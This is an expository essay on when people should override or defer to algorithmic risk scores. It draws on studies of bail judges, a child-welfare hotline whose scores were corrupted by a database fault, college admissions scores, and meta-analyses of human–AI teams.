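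A judge may override an algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people, which isn't a failure of prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the defendants each judge released with those the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. Judges got cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk.

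On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% beat the algorithm. The two groups overrode it about equally often, for similar-looking defendants, and had similar experience and political affiliations. The clearest difference in their backgrounds was that the judges who beat the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

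The good judges differed from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, like the copies of the New York judges. The good judges did better than their copies, so they were using real knowledge when they departed from their habits. The others did worse than their copies, partly because they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant in another of their cases was arrested for a violent crime while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance to race and other demographic facts, while the good judges cared more about mental health, addiction and money problems.

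So for most judges, overrides brought back the noise that the algorithm could have removed. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the 10% who override well, which makes it hard to limit overrides to them.

Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. For defendants, this is occasion noise, since someone arrested just before the election may be jailed when they would have been released after it.

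### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows the harm a strict rule against overrides can do, even though the bail evidence makes such a rule look attractive. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect there, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in care or be the subject of another report. If the score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

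The county later discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some facts about families, so some of the scores on the screen were wrong, usually by a little and sometimes by a lot. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how people treat bad advice, since giving it to them on purpose would be unethical. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived.

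Workers used the scores. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but they investigated more high-risk families and fewer low-risk ones. Among the reports that should have carried the highest warning, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers also noticed many of the errors. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were mostly right, since after a visit, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores and for 15% of the others. The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all reports flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

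De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could hear the call and look up the family's records themselves, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. Workers who have never decided without a score may be worse at noticing when one is wrong. The study also can't show how often workers departed from correct scores.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the same county in which workers' judgment narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and White children were investigated, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Human discretion does not always have this effect, and the paper also cites an earlier finding by Albright that Kentucky judges departed from the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for comparable White ones.

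### Two scores for the same college applicant

Lee and colleagues tested whether an arbitrary choice of model affects the people being scored. During the 2022 admissions round at a highly selective American university, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications, with each score supplied by one of two models chosen at random. Both models predicted the university's past admissions decisions with about equal accuracy, but one was trained on one year of applications and the other on two. They gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 points.

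Where the models disagreed, showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The effect was no larger when the models disagreed widely. Predictive multiplicity therefore mostly did not carry over into the officers' decisions, though it could have decided the outcome for people near a cut-off.

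The result is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because only about 4% of these applicants got in and the margin of error allows a true effect of up to about 1 percentage point, a quarter of their chance of admission. If officers barely respond to a score, it also can't do much to reduce the noise between them. Lee and colleagues stress that the university offered the score to direct attention and never used it as a threshold, so officers had little reason to follow it.

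Small effects like this are common. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in which giving judges a widely used bail score had little overall effect on their decisions. They also cite Brayne and Christin's fieldwork in a police department and a court, which found that where staff accepted such tools, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organisation. An organisation that counts only recorded overrides could therefore conclude that noise had fallen when it had moved elsewhere.

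### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People can misuse an algorithm's advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias is following an algorithm despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into omissions, such as a pilot missing a fault because no warning light came on, and commissions, such as a doctor ordering an invasive test because the software suggested it. Algorithm aversion is ignoring an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than the person.

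Aversion leaves people's noise where it was. Automation bias removes the noise along with the independent check, so the algorithm's errors become everyone's errors.

Whether people show automation bias or algorithm aversion depends partly on the task. Research on automation bias mostly concerns cockpits and medical diagnosis, where someone could in principle know the answer at the time. The bias is worse when tasks are complex or time is short, and weaker when people have to account for their decisions. Research on aversion mostly concerns forecasts of sales, students' grades or rearrests, where even the best forecaster is often wrong and every failure is easy to see. People are more willing to use an algorithm's output when they have some control over it.

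A person who avoids both extremes must also depart from the algorithm in the right cases. Suppose an algorithm gets 80 out of 100 yes/no decisions right, and a person reverses 20 of them at random. On average, 16 of those were right and 4 were wrong, so the total falls from 80 to 68. Reversals help only if more than half of them correct mistakes, and only a fifth of the algorithm's decisions are mistakes. This gets harder as the algorithm improves. If it got 95 right, only 5 reversals could help, and the person would have to leave almost all the other decisions alone.

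The hotline workers seem to have had this skill for one type of error, since a family's records could show that a score was based on false zeros. Most of the bail judges lacked it. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people supervising an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

### What experiments say about combinations

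Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an algorithm did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the algorithm. Explaining the algorithm's answers or stating how confident it was made no significant difference.

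The average hides a sharp split. When people were better than the algorithm on their own, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the algorithm was better, adding a person made it worse, by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments with the same design illustrate this:

| Task | Algorithm alone | People alone | People with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
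| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The override calculation is consistent with this. Combining people with algorithms led to losses on tasks where people chose between set options. On tasks where they created something, such as text or images, there was a small gain that may be due to chance. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Only three experiments divided the work between person and algorithm in advance, too few to tell whether that works better.

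*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of this work, reports a similar pattern. People working with an algorithm outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results, but they fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35 across the 171 results that allow the comparison. If these losses come mainly from tasks where the algorithm is already better, they should become more common as models improve, so a human reviewer does not guarantee accuracy.

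Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments were unfair to people. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures and found that a typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session, and that only 10 papers included any feedback on the right answers. The human–AI combination fell short by 0.17 without feedback and came out ahead by 0.12 with it. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 when people also got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't.

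This objection is plausible, because people can't learn when to distrust an algorithm unless they find out when it was wrong. But the estimates with feedback are uncertain enough to be compatible with no gain, and no study in the set varied feedback experimentally. The objection is also of little use to underwriters and sentencing judges, who seldom or never learn whether they were right.

### When replacement helps

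Full replacement reduces error when several conditions hold together, and the cases above satisfy them to different degrees.

An algorithm can improve on human judges only if the outcome it predicts is measurable and is the one that matters for the decision. Bail in the mid-Atlantic city comes close to meeting both conditions, because the law names the aim and courts record who fails to appear or gets arrested again. Virginia's sentencing score measured the risk of reoffending reasonably well, but it failed the second condition because judges and the public also care about how much blame a 19-year-old deserves. The hospital algorithm failed the same condition because it predicted costs.

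New cases have to resemble the ones the algorithm learned from. The admissions models ranked an admitted applicant above a rejected one about 87% of the time in one year's regular round and about 81% in the next year's early round, where the applicants were different. The hotline's model had learned from correct records, but a database fault then gave it records with parts of families' histories missing.

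For an algorithm to improve decisions, the people it replaces or advises must have little useful information that it lacks. Most bail judges met this condition because their extra information misled them, but the best tenth did not. Hotline workers clearly did not meet it either, since they were speaking with the caller.

Replacing people with an algorithm reduces error when the algorithm's squared bias, plus any squared noise of its own, is smaller than the people's squared bias plus their squared noise. The algorithm's bias has to be averaged over all kinds of case so that it includes shared case error. The federal judges of 1981 were so noisy that an algorithm could have had a bias of more than three years and still done better. For yes/no tasks, the comparison is between how often each is wrong. The hotel-review algorithm was wrong 27% of the time and people 45%, so replacing them would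 have helped, and would have worked better than advising them. The bird algorithm was also wrong 27% of the time, but people were wrong only 19%. Replacing them would have added 8 mistakes in every 100 photographs, while advising them removed 9.

Finally, people must be able to detect errors and appeal them. Bail meets this condition only partly, because needless detentions don't show up in the data. Stevenson and Doleac note that voters may not notice these detentions either, though voters punish judges for releasing someone who then commits a crime. The city's reports list each fact behind a score, so a defendant could challenge a wrong count of earlier arrests, but a wrong prediction based on a correct count is much harder to challenge.

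The hotline is the clearest case where replacement would have made things worse. If the county had investigated only reports with a displayed score of 16 or more, it would have dismissed every family whose score the fault had pushed below that line. Workers picked out those families, and most of their visits in the 11 to 15 band led to help. Bail in the mid-Atlantic city is the best case for replacement, if the city also checks the people it jails.

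### Guidelines, averages and structured assessments

An organisation that does not meet all of these conditions can still reduce noise without an algorithm. Kahneman and colleagues focused mostly on such methods.

Guidelines narrow the range of permitted answers. The US Sentencing Guidelines made judges' sentences more alike, but they also bound every judge to the contested ratio for crack cocaine. As with algorithms, people follow guidelines even when they are wrong. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used arithmetic mistakes in guideline calculations to show that a wrong recommendation changes the sentence. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on such mistakes in Maryland, which found that judges tended to accept a mistakenly light recommendation for a violent offender and to discount one that was mistakenly heavy.

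Averaging independent judgments is the most reliable way to reduce noise, and the most expensive. If four federal judges sentenced each offender separately and the court used the average, noise would fall from 3.4 years (the book's figure for the 1981 study) to 1.7 years. The court would have to pay for four judges, and the errors they share would remain.

An algorithm can be a cheap extra member of such a group. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from several people and several models did best, because people and models made different mistakes. This doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, because in most of their experiments one person saw the algorithm's answer and then decided. Pooling spares people from deciding whom to trust,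 which they do badly. To get this benefit, an organisation should collect the human judgment before showing anyone the algorithm's.

In a structured assessment, everyone gathers the same information, scores the same qualities one at a time, and forms an overall opinion last. This costs little and suits jobs with no measurable outcome. But the psychologists in Yu and Kuncel's study rated seven qualities separately and still lost much of the value of those ratings by combining them in their heads. The scores also need to be combined by a rule, even if it only adds them up, and such a rule is already a simple algorithm.

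A structured process can also incorporate what the best judges know. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching bail judges to consider a defendant's financial resources when setting money bail, as the good judges do. If every judge had to record money problems, addiction and mental health on the same form, the weaker judges would at least be looking at the right facts, and the next version of the algorithm could use them.
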